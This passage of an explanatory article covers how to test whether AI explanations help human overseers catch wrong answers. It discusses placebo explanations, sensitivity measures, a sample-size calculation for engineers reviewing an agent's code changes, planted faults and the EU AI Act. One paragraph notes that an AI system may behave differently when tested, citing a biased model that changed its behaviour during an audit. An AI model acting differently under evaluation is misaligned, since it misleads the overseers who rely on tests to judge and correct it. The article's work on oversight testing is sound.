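A real explanation could beat a poor placebo, such as the nonsensical random highlights in the experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, without being useful. Before the main experiment, a separate group of readers should therefore confirm that the placebo looks as natural as the real explanation.

To show that an explanation helps, a test has to find that it improves people's sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones, more than a placebo explanation does. Persuading more people than a good placebo isn't enough, because a false medical argument for the wrong drug will also persuade more people than an empty sentence does.

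Researchers can also change the explanations while keeping the answers the same. Jacovi and colleagues cite Kaur and colleagues (2020) as evidence that even data scientists develop unwarranted trust. Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience and showed them charts explaining how a model predicted income. In the charts shown to about half of them, the feature names were rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important.

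People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so the content of the explanations affected their beliefs. But they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable and no more likely to voice suspicions about the model, and they rated it equally ready for use. About two thirds of all participants rated its readiness favourably. With roughly 50 people in each group, the survey could have missed modest differences. Still, a team that asked only about confidence in the model would have concluded that its staff would catch a nonsensical explanation, even though most were ready to deploy the model.

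In a smaller study by the same researchers, 11 data scientists used the tools themselves and answered questions about six kinds of problem. They identified 2.5 problems each on average, but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw that being 38 years old strongly raised a person's predicted income, could not say why, and decided it made sense.

Swapping in an explanation that obviously belongs to another question tests only whether people read it. In a harder version, everyone sees the same decision, but some people get a faithful explanation and others get a plausible but unfaithful one. With the credit model that used postcodes, one group would read that it rejected an applicant because of his postcode, and the other that it rejected him because his savings were too low. If both groups trusted the model equally, they would not be responding to the stated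 reasons. If the first group trusted it less, that would show only that people care about the stated reason, since the second group could not tell from the text that its explanation was false.

### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its behaviour on new cases. In a prediction test, people study some of the model's answers and explanations and then guess its answers on cases they haven't seen.

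Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people guess the model's price for each apartment before they saw the price. People who saw a formula with only two features guessed best, but they were no better at judging when to rely on the model. They didn't follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates, and they were not better at correcting its large mistakes.

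Prediction tests can also overstate how well people understand an AI. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, anyone who can solve the problems will predict 95 percent of its answers without knowing anything about it. It is more informative to score people only on the cases the AI gets wrong, or to ask them which cases those will be.

A person can score very well on a prediction test and still misunderstand the model. In the earlier bank example, a loan officer who believed the misleading explanation would predict 98 percent of the model's decisions. The test would show that the explanation was wrong only if it included enough of the few applicants for whom the explanation gives the wrong decision. Jacovi and colleagues also warn against relying on prediction alone, because people may be basing their predictions on something, such as the interface, that will be missing in other situations.

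### A complete test for an oversight team

Suppose an AI agent proposes code changes, each with a written explanation, and a company's engineers approve or reject them. The company wants to know whether the explanations help.

The experiment should start from a specific expectation, for example, that each change does what was requested and breaks nothing else. The team then takes several hundred changes from the agent's real work. Senior engineers identify the faulty ones by examining each change for much longer than a normal review allows. The faults should be the agent's own, and there should be many different ones so that the result doesn't depend on a few cases.

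The participants should be the engineers who do the job. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers, and seven of the studies used a simulated AI. Each engineer reviews 120 changes, with the usual tools and time limits:

| | No explanation | Agent's explanation | Placebo explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound changes | 20 | 20 | 20 |
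| Faulty changes | 20 | 20 | 20 |

No engineer sees the same change twice. The changes rotate through three conditions, so some engineers see a given change without an explanation, others see it with the agent's explanation, and the rest see it with a placebo. The engineers find out whether they were right only at the end, because earlier feedback would let them learn about the agent from its track record.

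Trust requires risk, so the engineers need something to lose. A bonus can create that risk if its deductions reflect the real harm of each error, for example four points for approving a faulty change and one for rejecting a sound one. The team should also ask the engineers beforehand whether they think the agent makes mistakes and whether those mistakes would matter.

For each change, the engineers decide whether to approve it and state the probability that it is sound. Both are useful because people don't always turn their beliefs into good decisions. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Guo and colleagues found that these people did better when they gave probabilities than when they gave yes-or-no answers. The team should also record how long each review takes and whether the engineer ran the code.

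The main outcome is the difference in d′ between changes with the agent's explanation and changes without one. The team should commit to it in writing before the experiment starts, or it will be tempted to report whichever measure looks best. Say that without explanations, engineers approve 80 percent of sound changes and 50 percent of faulty ones. The smallest improvement worth having is a drop from 50 to 40 percent for faulty changes, with no drop for sound ones. This would raise d′ by 0.253, from 0.84 to 1.09. The required number of sound changes, and also of faulty ones, in each of the two conditions is

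n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / D²

The number 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. D is the change in d′. V is the sum of p(1 − p)/h² over the four approval rates p, where h is the height of the standard bell curve at z(p). Here V is 7.26, so

n = 7.84 × 7.26 / 0.253² ≈ 890

This number is too low because reviews by the same engineer aren't independent. For example, some engineers will benefit from explanations more than others. If each engineer does 20 reviews in each cell of the table, and any two of those 20 correlate at 0.05, the number goes up by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 1,740 reviews per cell. That requires 87 engineers. At ten minutes each, the reviews will take about 1,740 hours in total.

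Few companies can run a test this large. A team of 12 engineers who do the same 120 reviews could reliably detect only an increase in d′ of about 0.7, such as a drop in approval of faulty changes from 50 to 25 percent. The team might save time by comparing only approvals of faulty changes, which needs about 385 reviews per condition before the same adjustment, but then it couldn't tell whether engineers were judging better or just approving less. A small team would do better to pool its results with other teams that use the same agent, and to treat a null result as uninformative.

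If the agent's explanations raise approval of sound and faulty changes alike, and the placebos do the same, most of the added trust is induced. If d′ rises with the agent's explanations but not with the placebos, the content of the explanations is helping. A last session can test directly whether trust depends on the agent's quality. Half of the engineers review changes by an older, weaker version of the agent, with its own explanations, and nobody tells them about the replacement. If the average probability they give drops no more than the other half's, the engineers may be good at spotting particular faults but won't notice when the whole system gets worse.

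### Rare errors

Half of the changes in this experiment are faulty, compared with perhaps 2 percent in the engineers' normal work. The experiment uses a higher rate because, as Palod and colleagues explain, people who trust every answer from a nearly perfect AI are nearly always right, so every kind of explanation seems to work. But people who keep finding faults will probably look harder than people who rarely find any. The engineers' sensitivity may not carry over to their normal work, and their leniency almost certainly won't.

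Measuring them at the real error rate of 2 percent takes far more reviews. The team would need 19,250 reviews per condition to get 385 reviews of faulty changes.

The alternative is to add known faulty changes to the engineers' normal work. If they review 1,000 changes a month, of which about 20 are faulty, adding 30 more raises the share of faulty changes only to about 5 percent and provides 360 known faults a year. The engineers should know that faults are planted, but not when, and the system must block any planted fault that they approve. Even if the engineers catch all 30 faults in the first month, they could still be missing almost 10 percent of such faults in the long run. The test also doesn't measure how well they catch kinds of fault that the team has never seen.

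### Practice and changing behaviour

Most experiments take an hour or less, while overseers may use the same system for years. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time. Practice can change how useful an explanation is, as it did for the raters in Jain and colleagues' study.

People tend to trust a model less after seeing it err, so Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues left the apartments that the model priced badly until the end in most of their experiments. This kept the errors from affecting participants' earlier answers, but it also meant that the experiments measured how people react to a first serious error, not to later ones. The company in the example should repeat its test with new changes every few months and after each update, and compare engineers who have used the agent for different lengths of time.

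An AI system may behave differently when it is being tested, as the biased model in the work by Slack and colleagues did during an audit. If the company had asked its agent to produce changes specially for the experiment, the explanations might not have been typical of its normal work. Choosing changes at random from finished work avoids this problem, as long as the company, not the agent's developer, chooses them. It doesn't help with behaviour that appears only in situations that haven't come up yet.

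The engineers may also behave differently if they know they are in an experiment, for example by reading explanations they would normally skip. Planting faults in normal work gives a more realistic picture, and the team can check whether the engineers are behaving as usual by comparing review times during the experiment with those in an ordinary week.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The systems must come with instructions that cover, among other things, their accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to interpret the output, override it, and remain aware of automation bias.

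Neither article applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems days before they were due to apply. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Once the rules apply, organisations that use high-risk systems must also ensure that their overseers are competent, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

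Neither article requires anyone to test whether explanations help overseers reject wrong answers. Article 9 requires providers to test that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, including those on oversight, but it doesn't prescribe experiments with overseers. The details may come from technical standards, which could, but need not, call for tests like the ones described here. These standards were still unpublished when Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) appeared in July. Once they are published, providers who follow them will be presumed to comply with the Act.
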